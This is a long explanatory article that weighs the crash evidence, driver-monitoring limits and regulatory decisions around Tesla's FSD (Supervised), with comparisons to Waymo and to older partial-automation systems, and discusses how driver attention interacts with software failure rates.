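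A smaller study recorded where drivers looked in the five seconds before 28,307 lane changes in Europe. With FSD, 92% made at least one relevant check before the car crossed the line in either direction. When driving by hand, 91% did so before moving left and 81% before moving right. But the drivers were Tesla's engineering drivers, whose job was to supervise, and a glance at the car's screen counted as a check. Tesla says it found consistent results in demonstration drives with people who were not trained safety drivers.

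The cabin monitoring detected 0.44 signs of fatigue per 1,000 highway miles with FSD, 67% less than the 1.34 detected during manual driving. Steering for hours is tiring, so FSD could have a real benefit here. But Tesla's drowsiness warning relies partly on driving patterns, and signs of fatigue in those patterns may be harder to detect when the car is steering. The study also covers only 3.6 million miles, and drivers choose when to switch the system on. The comparison will overstate FSD's benefit if tired drivers prefer to steer for themselves, and understate it if they prefer to let the car steer.

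### The European customer figures

Europe's record is newer and much smaller. By 24 August 2026, about 70,000 owners in five countries had driven 102 million km (63 million miles) with the system. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard*, gives the collisions for these cars and for hand-driven Teslas with active safety:

| Road | With FSD | By hand | Tesla's claimed advantage |
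|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 3 in 65.5 million km | 137 in 578.1 million km | 5.1 times fewer |
| Other roads | 9 in 36.6 million km | 490 in 717.6 million km | 2.7 times fewer |
| All roads | 12 in 102.1 million km | 627 in 1,295.7 million km | 4.1 times fewer |

The mix of roads again exaggerates FSD's overall advantage. Over the same highway and non-highway distances, hand-driven cars would have had about 40 collisions to FSD's 12, or 3.4 times as many. Unlike in the American data, chance matters here because FSD had only 12 collisions, and the 95% range for that ratio is about 1.9 to 6.5.

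Tesla claimed an advantage of 3.5 times for the Netherlands in early June, 5.2 times for all five countries in late July, and 4.1 times a month later. The figure fell after July because there were six collisions in the next 36 million km, as many as in the first 66 million. The higher collision rate could be due to bad luck or to drivers becoming less careful, and a few more months of driving would help tell which.

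### What insurance records show about older systems

Tesla's comparisons measure crashes while the system is on. Insurers can instead compare cars that have a system with similar cars that don't, whether or not the driver was using it. This includes every mile, so the result doesn't depend on drivers choosing easy miles for the system. But it also dilutes any benefit. If a system halves crashes while it is on but handles only half of the driving, the car's total falls by a quarter.

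The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), IIHS's sister organisation, made such comparisons using claims from insurers that cover 85% of private passenger vehicles in the United States. IIHS (2024) reports that 2017–19 Nissan Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles. Adding Nissan's partial automation, ProPILOT Assist, did not reduce these claims further. In 2013–17 BMW and Mini cars, warnings and emergency braking reduced such claims by 13%, and by 25% in cars that also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead. Partial automation again brought no statistically clear improvement.

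The claims did not record the type of road, so minor car-park collisions could have hidden a benefit on motorways. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore examined police-reported crashes of the same models in 17 states. At first, ProPILOT Assist seemed useful. Rogues with it ran into the vehicle ahead 62% less often than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features, while Rogues with just warnings, emergency braking and adaptive cruise control did so 54% less often.

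Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had lower crash rates, but the difference was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use the system. Below 37 mph, its lane centring works only when following another vehicle. Something else about the cars or their drivers had to be involved. Cicchino found that the differences were largest in the dark and that Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better headlights. The headlights accounted for at least part of the apparent benefit of automation.

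IIHS concluded that partial automation is a convenience, "like power windows or heated seats", and not a safety technology. That is a fair conclusion about the cars it studied, but it is weak evidence about FSD (Supervised), which drives on far more kinds of road and runs on much newer software. Tesla's figures still call for caution, because a hidden difference between cars, such as better headlights, can look like a benefit of the software. It would be useful to compare the crash rate over all miles driven by FSD subscribers with that of similar owners who don't subscribe, and Tesla has the data to do this.

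### Federal counts without mileage

The crash reports that carmakers file with NHTSA don't depend on Tesla's choice of a five-second window. In those reports, crashes with Tesla's driver assistance on rose from 135 in March 2026 to 207 in May, 209 in June and 236 in July. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports that July's total was the highest yet and included four crashes that killed seven people.

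These counts combine FSD and Autopilot and do not include mileage. A 75% rise in four months could mean that crashes became more frequent per mile, or only that people drove 75% further. NHTSA warns that it has not adjusted the data for distance travelled. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), two senators urged the agency to make companies report mileage, road type and operating conditions. NHTSA has described its reporting system as an early warning of defects, and it works better for that than for comparing crash rates.

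Motorhead argues that FSD is getting worse, partly on the basis of the same reports. Between January and September 2026, Tesla reported 536 airbag crashes on highways and 414 on other roads, up 160% and 186% from a year earlier. Those percentages imply a total of about 350 in the same months of 2025. But Tesla's dashboard lists 322 major collisions in those months of 2025 just for FSD in cars with the newer computer. The full count, including older cars and Autopilot, must have been considerably higher. The federal figures for 2025 therefore look incomplete, and better reporting may explain part of the rise.

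The seven deaths in July allow a rough check of the larger safety claims. At the early-2026 pace of 20 million miles a day, FSD owners would have driven about 620 million miles that month, which would produce about seven deaths at the 2013 American death rate. Including Autopilot miles would raise the expected number, and one record month is far too little data to estimate a death rate. Still, the count doesn't suggest that the death rate has fallen by a factor of nine.

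### Why these figures cannot show what the software would do alone

Like the Dutch record, the rate of one major collision per 5.3 million miles measures the car and the driver together, so software of very different quality could produce the same rate. Suppose every collision began with a dangerous failure of the car. The car alone would then crash once per 530,000 miles if drivers caught 90% of such failures, and once per 5,300 miles if they caught 99.9%. Other road users cause some of the collisions, so the car alone would crash somewhat less often than this. But the crash rate isn't enough to determine what share of failures drivers caught.

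Changes in takeovers and collisions over time can help show whether the software improved. Every dangerous failure ends in a crash, a takeover or a lucky escape. Tesla reports that drivers took over less often in 2025 than in 2024, while collisions off the highways also fell. If drivers had only become less watchful, takeovers would have fallen but collisions would have risen. The software therefore probably improved on those roads, unless people also changed where they used it. These trends don't show how often it would crash without supervision.

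Tesla's Robotaxi service provides more direct evidence, though its record is short. By Motorhead's count, its driverless cars had 24 crashes in nearly 2 million miles through September 2026, and at least one crash put someone in hospital. That is about one crash per 80,000 miles, but this rate can't be compared with the 5.3 million miles figure because federal reports on driverless cars include minor crashes that would not set off an airbag. The cars also run a modified version of FSD. In three crashes since January, a remote operator was driving, so the record does not measure the software alone.

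### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo has a much longer driverless record. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the company's cars had driven more than 127 million miles with 80% fewer injury crashes and 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. By June 2026 the distance had more than doubled, to over 270 million miles, and Waymo's analysis still showed 82% fewer injury crashes, or about one for every 5.6 that human drivers would have had.

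Waymo compares its cars with human-driven cars more carefully than Tesla does. According to Reuters, it uses crashes of human-driven cars in the same cities, adjusts for the types of road and neighbourhood its cars drive through, and compares the same outcome for both groups, such as airbag deployments or serious injuries. It also publishes in peer-reviewed journals with outside researchers and describes the weaknesses of its data.

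Waymo's figures avoid the main bias in Tesla's because no driver can hand the car an easy stretch and take back a hard one. Waymo does choose where and when its cars run, so it matters that the human figures are matched to the same places. The benchmark is still the average driver, so a sober owner of a new car would see less than the 82% reduction.

The figures of 5.6 times fewer injury crashes for Waymo and 2.0 times fewer major collisions for FSD don't measure the gap between the two systems. Waymo's figure compares its software with average human drivers in the same cities, while Tesla's compares a supervised car with a modern Tesla driven manually. A direct comparison would need to count the same kinds of crash on the same streets, with no driver in the Tesla to prevent them.

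## Driver monitoring and the rules that require attention

Every crash rate for a supervised car depends partly on how closely drivers watch the road, so carmakers fit sensors to check. These driver monitoring systems measure attention only indirectly, by detecting behavior that usually accompanies it, such as keeping a hand on the wheel or eyes on the road. A driver can do either while thinking about something else.

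### What a torque sensor misses

The older method uses a torque sensor to measure the twisting force on the steering wheel. A hand resting on the wheel usually pulls it slightly to one side, and the car treats this pull as a sign that the driver is attentive. If the sensor registers no force for a while, the car displays a reminder. In the Teslas that IIHS and MIT tested, according to IIHS, drivers could clear the reminder by turning the wheel slightly, tapping the indicator stalk or toggling a dial on the wheel, none of which requires looking at the road.

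Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, told Fortune (2022) that it is easy to "have a hand on the wheel and be completely disengaged". The crash evidence at the time supported his point. NHTSA was investigating crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit stationary emergency vehicles, and Reuters reported that in most of them the drivers had complied with the car's attention warnings. For the crashes with video, the agency estimated that drivers should have seen the emergency vehicle an average of eight seconds before impact. At 70 mph, a car travels more than 800 feet in that time, over twice the distance an alert driver needs to stop.

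### What a camera misses

A cabin camera films the driver's face, and software estimates where the head is pointing and, if the eyes are visible, where they are looking. This can catch a driver who holds the wheel while reading a message in their lap. Tesla uses both a camera and a torque sensor for FSD (Supervised).

A camera system can still fail because of the rule it uses to decide when to warn the driver. BlueCruise's failed this way because it restarted its count of time spent looking away whenever the driver glanced at the road. If the car instead warned drivers once they had looked away for a total of 10 seconds in any 30-second period, a driver who repeatedly looked down for four seconds and up for one would get a warning after 12 seconds.

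Better software could fix that rule, and it might also learn to distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. Detecting a driver who looks ahead without following events is much harder. Of the 21 drivers who crashed in Volvo's test-track experiment, about six had not looked away much in the half hour before, so even perfect gaze tracking would have given little basis for warning them. Some drivers also deliberately evade the checks.

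Stricter monitoring causes more false alarms. If a driver is inattentive 5% of the time and the software is right 95% of the time, whether or not the driver is attentive, it will correctly flag 4.75% of all moments (95% of 5%) and wrongly flag another 4.75% (5% of 95%). Half of its warnings will therefore go to a driver who is watching the road. A carmaker can reduce false alarms by delaying each warning, but a car at 70 mph travels 513 feet during a five-second delay.

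### Warnings, stops and suspensions

If the driver does not respond to the first reminder, the car repeats it more insistently, usually adding sound. If the driver remains inattentive, FSD (Supervised) instructs them to take over immediately, and if they still do nothing, the car slows to a stop. Tesla says the timing adapts to the driving situation and the driver's behaviour. A driver who ignores too many warnings may also temporarily lose access to the system.

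The warnings work on a distracted driver. The stop is mainly for a driver who is asleep or ill, and it prevents the car from driving for miles unsupervised, but it can leave the car stationary in a fast lane. A suspension gives drivers a reason to pay attention on later trips, and it mostly affects the worst offenders, such as the one driver who had most of the lockouts in the IIHS trial with Autopilot.

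Drivers respond to escalating warnings. In the same trial, they reacted to the first reminder within about three seconds on average, and only 72 of the 3,858 warnings escalated. However, they learned to clear the reminders without becoming more attentive. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, concluded that escalating reminders are very effective at changing what drivers do, but that carmakers need better safeguards so that drivers also pay more attention.

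### Letting the driver share the steering

Another approach is to give the driver something to do. Some cars have cooperative steering, which lets the driver steer gently within the lane while lane centring stays on. In others, the same movement switches lane centring off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes a survey that compared the two designs.

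Mueller surveyed 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist allow cooperative steering, while General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot do not. Each of these two groups included one system that allowed hands-free driving and one that required hands on the wheel, which makes the comparison fairer. The owners watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of their own make of car, with the automation on. In one video the road was clear. In the others, the car overtook a pickup towing a trailer that either stayed on the lane line or weaved across it.

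| Situation | Would steer to one side of the lane | Would keep their hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 36% more likely with cooperative steering | Little difference |
| Trailer on the lane line | 26% more likely | 40% less likely |
| Trailer weaving | 29% more likely | 48% less likely |

Owners of both kinds of car tended to believe that their system stayed on when they steered, even when it did not, so their knowledge of the design probably does not explain why their answers differed. Mueller suggests that drivers become reluctant to intervene when they have to switch the system back on each time they steer.

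That explanation is plausible, but the survey recorded only what people said they would do. Ford and Nissan owners may also differ from Tesla owners in ways unrelated to steering. Even if the effect is real, it concerns small corrections within a lane and may not help much when a car is about to run a red light. Still, cooperative steering costs little and has no obvious safety drawback, so it is a sensible feature to look for in a car.

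IIHS also rates the safeguards in partial automation systems, and its tests include a gentle steering manoeuvre like the one in the survey. No law requires carmakers to pass, so the ratings can influence them only through buyers' choices and bad publicity.

### The 2023 Autopilot recall

The largest attempt to improve monitoring in cars already on the road began in December 2023, when Tesla recalled about two million cars with Autopilot. NHTSA had investigated for more than two years whether the system kept drivers attentive, and found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). In its closing summary, NHTSA blamed a mismatch between a "weak driver engagement system" and the wide freedom Autopilot gave drivers to use it.

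The remedy was an over-the-air update that addressed five problems, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists:

| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| Drivers turn the wheel by accident, which cancels the automatic steering but leaves the cruise control on | An optional setting that cancels both, so that the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers use Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention checks on the approach to traffic lights and similar controls |
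| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as they switch Autopilot on | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
| Drivers stop paying attention later in the trip | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the cabin camera is available |
| Drivers overlook the warnings | Larger text, placed higher on the screen in the Model 3 and Model Y |

Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. It already knew of 20 crashes in cars that had received the update. In nine the car hit something in its path, in six it lost grip on the road, and in five the driver had accidentally cancelled the automatic steering. When NHTSA's testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began.

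The setting meant to prevent confusion about the steering was off by default in recalled cars, and owners could change it, even while driving. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the closer monitoring that begins when a driver switches the system on, and NHTSA wanted to know why. The change shows a general weakness of software recalls, because a carmaker can loosen a software safeguard in any later update, whereas a new brake part stays in the car.

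Philip Koopman, the critic of Tesla's crash statistics, said in Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* that Tesla "tried to do the least possible remedy". The optional setting supports his claim. The 20 crashes are weaker evidence, because even a good remedy would not prevent every crash in a fleet of two million cars. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update to find out whether the remedy had reduced crashes. The agency appears not to have published a conclusion.

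By the end of 2025, Tesla had installed the update in 98.8% of the recalled cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That completion rate is excellent, but it doesn't show whether the update works. NHTSA's follow-up inquiry also excludes FSD (Supervised), so its result would not settle whether monitoring works in that more capable system.

### Texting and sleeping drivers

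While NHTSA was asking whether Tesla's warnings were strict enough, the company relaxed some of them. In December 2025, an owner asked Elon Musk whether drivers could text while using version 14.2.1 of FSD. Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes" (Fortune, 2025). Safety experts cited by Fortune called this plainly illegal. According to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Allows Texting While Using FSD In Certain Situations* (2025), the car would not warn these drivers or switch FSD off. Tesla did not accept liability for what might happen while they texted.

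Adjusting warnings to traffic has some merit, because a driver crawling in a queue has less need to watch constantly than one approaching a busy junction, and fewer needless warnings might make people take the rest more seriously. But the car has to judge the traffic with the same kind of software whose mistakes the driver is supposed to catch. If it fails to detect a stalled lorry ahead, it may classify the road as clear and let the driver keep texting, which will also make the driver slower to take over.

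Tesla has also suggested FSD to drivers when their cars detected that they were tired. *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), from the office of Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, quotes one such message as "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". Krishnamoorthi objects that the message encourages people to use a supervised system just when they are least able to supervise it.

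Whether the message makes drivers safer depends on what they would otherwise do. A car that fails dangerously once in 50,000 miles will crash about that often if its driver is asleep. That is far safer than falling asleep while steering an ordinary car, but much more dangerous than stopping to rest. A message that recommended a break first would avoid the problem.

Krishnamoorthi wrote to the transport secretary in September 2026, after NBC News identified 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them posted that year. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that one owner told the broadcaster that "as it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away". Research on automation complacency would predict this.

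Forty-three videos can't show how common sleeping is among 1.74 million paying users. Some clips may be staged, and most people who doze off are not filming themselves. The videos do suggest that the monitoring sometimes misses sleeping drivers, who are much easier to detect than daydreaming ones. Estimating how often drivers fall asleep would require Tesla's records of warnings and forced stops.

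In the letter, Krishnamoorthi asks what data NHTSA has on drowsiness in crashes, and whether it has tested the cabin camera when something blocks the camera's view of the driver. He also asks what findings would lead the agency to treat poor monitoring as a safety defect. He requested written answers by 30 September. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that neither Tesla nor the government immediately commented.

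### No American standard

The question about defects is hard to answer because the United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring. Each carmaker decides how long a driver may look away, and NHTSA has to argue afterwards that the choice was unreasonable. But the agency stated in the Autopilot investigation that driver misuse does not necessarily rule out a defect in the car, so a company can't avoid a recall just by citing the manual.

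After investigating the two BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB called in March 2026 for national requirements, which it said were urgently needed. It noted that IIHS and Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, already have stricter tests. In letters dated 14 April, the NTSB (2026) made recommendations to NHTSA, the transport department and Ford.

The NTSB wants NHTSA to require every new Level 2 car to warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up, and to distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone in front of it. Warnings should use more than one sense, such as sight and sound, and come soon enough to minimize the time spent looking away. The NTSB also wants these cars to record driver warnings and system faults, and to notify the manufacturer after a serious crash. Ford had no direct way to learn that an airbag had deployed, so it could miss crashes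 it was supposed to report.

The NTSB recommended that the transport department's guidelines set maximum speeds that match what a car can handle, and keep emergency braking and speed control on whenever the automation is on. Ford's BlueCruise let drivers turn emergency braking off and cruise at up to 20 mph above the limit. The NTSB asked Ford to change both of these, and its driver monitoring, in new cars.

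These measures are well suited to the failures in San Antonio and Philadelphia, but they would do little about a driver who watches the road while thinking about something else. They also apply only to new cars. The NTSB repeated an older request for technology that prevents drunk driving, which is more relevant to the Philadelphia driver than any timer on glances away from the road. It also criticised NHTSA for missing the legal deadline to require that technology.

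The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot require them. It asked for replies within 90 days, but its earlier requests show how slow change can be. In 2017 it asked for standard data on what automated systems were doing before a crash, and in 2026 it closed those requests, classifying the response as unacceptable. In 2020 it asked NHTSA to help develop performance standards for driver monitoring, and NHTSA is still researching how to test whether monitoring systems prevent distraction. American rules on automatic emergency braking are further along. NHTSA has already issued a standard that covers conditions like those in both Ford crashes.

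### The European rule and Tesla's exemptions

In the European Union, a carmaker needs approval before it can sell a driver-assistance system. The relevant standard is UN Regulation 171, which covers systems that control steering and speed while the driver supervises. FSD (Supervised) does not fully comply with it. Tesla therefore applied under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which lets a national authority approve technology that the existing rules do not accommodate if the maker can show that it is at least equally safe. Tesla asked for five exemptions:

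| Subject | What the exemption would allow |
|---|---|
| Highways | The car starts manoeuvres such as lane changes itself and does not ask the driver to hold the wheel, provided it can monitor the driver visually |
| Other roads | The same on town streets and country roads |
| Inattentive drivers | The car may start a manoeuvre even if it has detected inattention or is warning the driver |
| Cornering | The car may corner harder than the regulation permits |
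| Speed | The car may sometimes exceed the speed limit it has detected, to match surrounding traffic |

The exemption for inattentive drivers seems to contradict the idea of supervision. Tesla supports it partly with its count of North American lane changes, few of which followed a request to look at the road. That count comes from the North American monitoring system, so it is indirect evidence about European cars. It also shows only that the situation is uncommon, which doesn't make it safe. A better argument is that refusing to manoeuvre can be dangerous too. If a lane is about to end, a car that waits for its driver to look up may reach the end before it can change lanes.

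For the speed exemption, Tesla analysed 708 randomly selected European driving samples in which the car exceeded the detected limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the car went no faster than the median speed of the surrounding traffic, but those other drivers may also have been speeding. Matching traffic can prevent conflicts on a motorway, but it does not reduce the harm to a pedestrian hit on an otherwise empty street.

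### The Dutch approval and its critics

The RDW granted provisional approval on 10 April 2026, after more than 18 months of assessment. The RDW says that, in addition to using Tesla's data, it carried out more than 1,000 test runs over more than 3,000 hours, on test tracks and public roads, and had its own experts review Tesla's statistical analysis. It concluded that "continuous and strict monitoring" of the driver makes the system at least as safe as other driver-assistance systems. This is a weaker claim than saying the system is safer than driving by hand, since IIHS found no clear safety benefit in the partial automation it studied.

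Popa reports that Dutch drivers must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they can switch the system on. A quiz can teach people what the car may fail to do, which BlueCruise's manual did not do well. It is less likely to keep them attentive months later, since instructions did little to prevent over-reliance in the laboratory. RDW also requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly, and can investigate further or impose measures if the reports show a problem.

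The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group in Brussels, asked the European Commission to pause the process. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* argues that drivers supervise a car less well when it seems more capable, and that monitoring can reduce this effect but not remove it. The system checks the driver's eyes and whether their hands are free to grip the wheel, and temporarily locks out drivers who are persistently inattentive. ETSC accepts that these checks help, but considers hands-off driving in towns too large a step to base on one national approval.

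ETSC's description of supervision agrees with the research. Even so, the system may not increase crashes, because better driving by the software may outweigh worse supervision by the driver. The European collision figures up to August somewhat support this. RDW's reply about its own tests does not address how ordinary owners will behave after a year. Only customer data can show that, which justifies monthly reports but gives little support for permanent approval in 2026.

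ETSC's complaints about procedure are harder to dismiss. The committee that decides for the whole EU meets in private and has no formal way to hear outside experts. If it authorises the system, the Commission must work to align UN Regulation 171 with that decision, so an exemption for one company could become the rule for all companies. The United Kingdom and Japan had already asked to pause work on expanding the regulation while countries gain experience with the systems it now allows.

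European regulators, unlike American ones, examine the evidence before a system goes on sale, but much of it stays confidential, and ETSC points out that Europe has no equivalent of the NTSB to investigate crashes. American investigators publish detailed findings, but by then the cars have been on the road for years.

### Decisions due in December 2026

EU countries may vote on 15 December. A Commission spokesperson confirmed the date in late November after an earlier meeting was postponed, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. By early December, twelve countries, most of them small, had recognised the Dutch approval, so the larger countries will decide the outcome.

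France had been one of the strongest critics, mainly over speeding and driver monitoring. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that the French transport minister announced on 4 December that the country would vote for EU approval. France has asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system on French roads and quick responses to driver feedback. Germany had already backed approval. Together the two countries have about a third of the EU's population, so their support makes a yes vote likely.

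Tesla made several concessions to get this far. Drivers could previously set the car to go up to 50% above the speed limit, and the maximum is now 10%. On a street with a limit of 50 km/h (31 mph), that lowers the top setting from 75 to 55 km/h, and the car's kinetic energy from 2.25 to 1.21 times what it would be at the limit. *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026) reports that the setting also returns to zero each time the driver starts the car. Warnings about inattention come earlier, and above 130 km/h (81 mph) drivers have to hold the wheel.

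In a letter reported by Jakobi, the Commission says that everyone involved considers further technical changes necessary before approval across the EU. The Netherlands had submitted a revised list on 10 November. Tesla can offer the system in every EU country if the vote succeeds, but if it fails, the existing national approvals, including the Dutch one, will lapse after six months.

China is the other large market where regulation has delayed Tesla. The company began sending the software to some cars there on 4 December, according to Claims Journal. Tesla's dossier for European regulators had already listed China among the countries where FSD (Supervised) was available, so this may be an expansion rather than a first release. The day before the rollout began, Musk told shareholders he expected regulatory approval in China and the EU by the end of the month.

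## Deciding whether and how to rely on supervised self-driving

Regulators decide whether owners may use a supervised system, but each owner still has to decide whether to switch it on. The crash rate again depends on the software and the driver together:

crashes from system failures per mile = dangerous failures per mile × (1 − share the driver catches)

### Software and driver in one estimate

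Some invented numbers show how software faults and driver attention interact. Suppose the first version of a system fails dangerously once per 1,000 miles. An owner who drives 12,000 miles a year sees such a failure about once a month, stays wary, and catches 99.9% of them, so the car crashes once per million miles.

An update then makes the software fail a tenth as often, once per 10,000 miles. The owner now goes ten months between failures, relaxes, and catches only 98% of them. The car crashes once per 500,000 miles, twice as often as before the update.

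To break even, the owner would have had to catch 99% of failures. In general, if software fails k times less often, the share of failures that the driver misses can grow by a factor of up to k before the total gets worse. In this example, the software improved tenfold but the share missed grew twentyfold, from 0.1% to 2%.

That growth has a ceiling, because nobody can miss more than 100% of failures. Once the software is good enough, the total falls again even with a poor supervisor:

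| Miles per dangerous failure | Share the driver catches | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 1 million |
| 10,000 | 98% | 500,000 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 1 million |
| 100,000 | 80% | 500,000 |
| 1 million | 50% | 2 million |
| 10 million | 0% | 10 million |

A system can be most dangerous in the middle of its development, when it fails too rarely to keep the driver alert but too often to drive alone. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, warn of this danger in prototypes supervised by test drivers. They argue that a developer should show that the test driver is alert, can handle a failure adequately, and faces a pattern of failures that a human can supervise. They add that a similar analysis could apply to highly capable cars sold to the public. A failure once every few years, without warning, is about the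 hardest pattern for an owner to supervise.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) adds the severity of the harm to the formula. Severity matters for cars too, since a driver might catch nearly every failure in town and still miss the one at 70 mph. The paper's version assumes that the degree of automation does not affect how often the system fails. With a supervised car, the bigger problem is that the failure rate affects how closely the driver watches, so the share of failures caught with one version of the software may not hold for the next.

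Nobody has published either number for FSD (Supervised) as ordinary owners use it. Tesla publishes collision figures, which depend on both. Experiments can measure the share of failures that drivers catch, but usually only when drivers have reason to expect them. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), the researchers programmed the car to head for a side collision with a motorcycle in every automated trial, and told participants in advance that the automation might detect objects wrongly. This is a sensible way to study how people intervene, but it can't show what an owner would do after three years without a dangerous failure.

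Tesla could probably estimate both numbers by simulating what the car would have done without each takeover. Until it publishes such estimates, the best evidence is that takeovers and collisions have both fallen on non-highway roads, which suggests that better software has outweighed any loss of driver attention there.

The same formula gives the share of failures an owner must catch for the system to be as safe as driving by hand. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a careful owner causes one crash per 2 million miles when driving by hand. If the car fails dangerously once per 10,000 miles, the owner has to catch 99.5% of the failures. The required share falls to 97.5% at one failure per 50,000 miles and to 50% at one per million. It is also lower for a worse driver, so the same car can make one member of a household safer and another less safe.

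### The case for relying on it

People crash too, often because they are distracted, drunk or tired, and none of these happens to software. Tesla's figures show about half as many major collisions with the software on the same mix of roads, but the real gain is probably smaller, since owners may use it mostly for the easier miles.

A second argument is that the car and the driver tend to fail in different situations, so each can catch the other's mistakes. As with emergency braking, the gain shrinks when conditions such as low sun or darkness cause both to fail. The gain also depends on the driver staying as watchful as before.

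The driver and the software can also both watch the road if the human drives and the software brakes only in an emergency. Automatic emergency braking works this way, and it leaves the driver with a task that holds attention. American insurance data on older cars favour this arrangement, since partial automation brought no clear benefit beyond that of emergency braking. But emergency braking doesn't address badly judged lane changes, and Tesla's evidence for its driving software is strongest on lane changes.

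Supervising the system may also leave a driver less tired on arrival, as Tesla's fatigue figures tentatively suggest. Using it from the start of a long drive may keep a rested person from getting tired, but someone who switches it on because they are already sleepy will supervise it poorly.

Supervised self-driving could also make travel considerably easier for some people, such as those who find long drives painful or motorway lane changes frightening. But the car still needs a licensed driver who can take control at once, and a stiff neck or slow reactions make takeovers harder as well as ordinary driving. A blind person can't supervise a Level 2 car and would need a driverless one.

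### The case against

The main objection is that drivers stop watching a car that rarely fails. *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020), a critique of the official automation levels, argues from nearly 70 years of research that designers should not depend on human supervision in complex, dangerous settings unless they plan for what the human and the machine each need. The paper calls it dangerous to "automate everything you can and leave the rest to the human". It also notes that the driver has to judge whether conditions are suitable for using the system, which is difficult for someone who doesn't know when its cameras stop working well.

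Defenders can reply that better software outweighs worse supervision. Tesla's collision figures support this claim for common crashes, but much less for rare and severe ones, where a driver's attention matters most and data are scarcest.

Another objection concerns people outside the car, such as cyclists, who neither chose the system nor enjoy the benefits its owner does. Defenders reply that cyclists also benefit if the system prevents crashes, but that holds only if the reduction in harm extends to them. For example, a system could cut total deaths on some set of roads from 100 to 80 a year while pedestrian deaths rose from 20 to 30. Tesla's figures couldn't rule this out, because its definition of a collision can leave out a pedestrian's death. For similar reasons, Koopman argues in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that a net reduction in harm is only the starting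 point for judging safety.

Society already lets some people impose risks on others while they learn. *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, an essay by the software entrepreneur Brad Templeton, concedes that testing prototypes with a human supervisor puts the public at risk, then compares it with letting teenagers learn to drive beside an adult. The comparison is fair on consent, since nobody asks pedestrians about learner drivers either. It is weaker on supervision, because a parent beside a learner sees mistakes every few minutes and expects more, while the owner of a good supervised car may see none for months. Unlike a learner's bad habit, which affects one car, a bad update can affect a million.

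Driving skill may also fade, as Bainbridge warned about the skills of plant operators. An owner who covers 12,000 miles a year and uses the system for 95% of them drives only 600 miles by hand. Experienced drivers can keep up their skill by regularly driving without the system. Someone who gets a licence and a supervised car in the same month has little skill to preserve, so the remedy is less obvious.

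Finally, the driver may take the blame for the machine's failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and a human operator with limited control can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and its maker. Her description closely fits a case in which a supervised car stops at a red light and then sets off while it is still red, since the driver is responsible but may have had only a second to act. The term poorly describes a driver who has spent ten minutes on a phone, because that person had plenty of control and gave it up. Calling them a scapegoat would excuse their negligence.

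### Going straight to driverless cars

Some people conclude that carmakers should offer only cars that need no driver, as Google decided to do after filming its employees asleep at the wheel. A company that does this has to detect its own mistakes instead of relying on customers to catch them, restrict where the cars go, and answer for the result. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes shows that this approach can work.

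But this option works only where robotaxis operate. Someone in a small town without them would have to wait years, and if supervised driving prevents crashes there in the meantime, banning it would lead to more deaths. Companies that skip the supervised product also still test their prototypes with people at the wheel. These drivers are a smaller group whom the company can train and film, but even they can fail, as Uber's backup driver did.

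The argument for skipping supervision works better as advice to carmakers than to owners. A company whose software is in the dangerous middle range has good reason not to sell it widely unless it can show that ordinary drivers catch its failures. An owner usually can't choose between a supervised car and a driverless one for the same trip. Where both are available, the driverless car is the right choice for anyone who wants to read or sleep on the way.

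### Who answers for a crash

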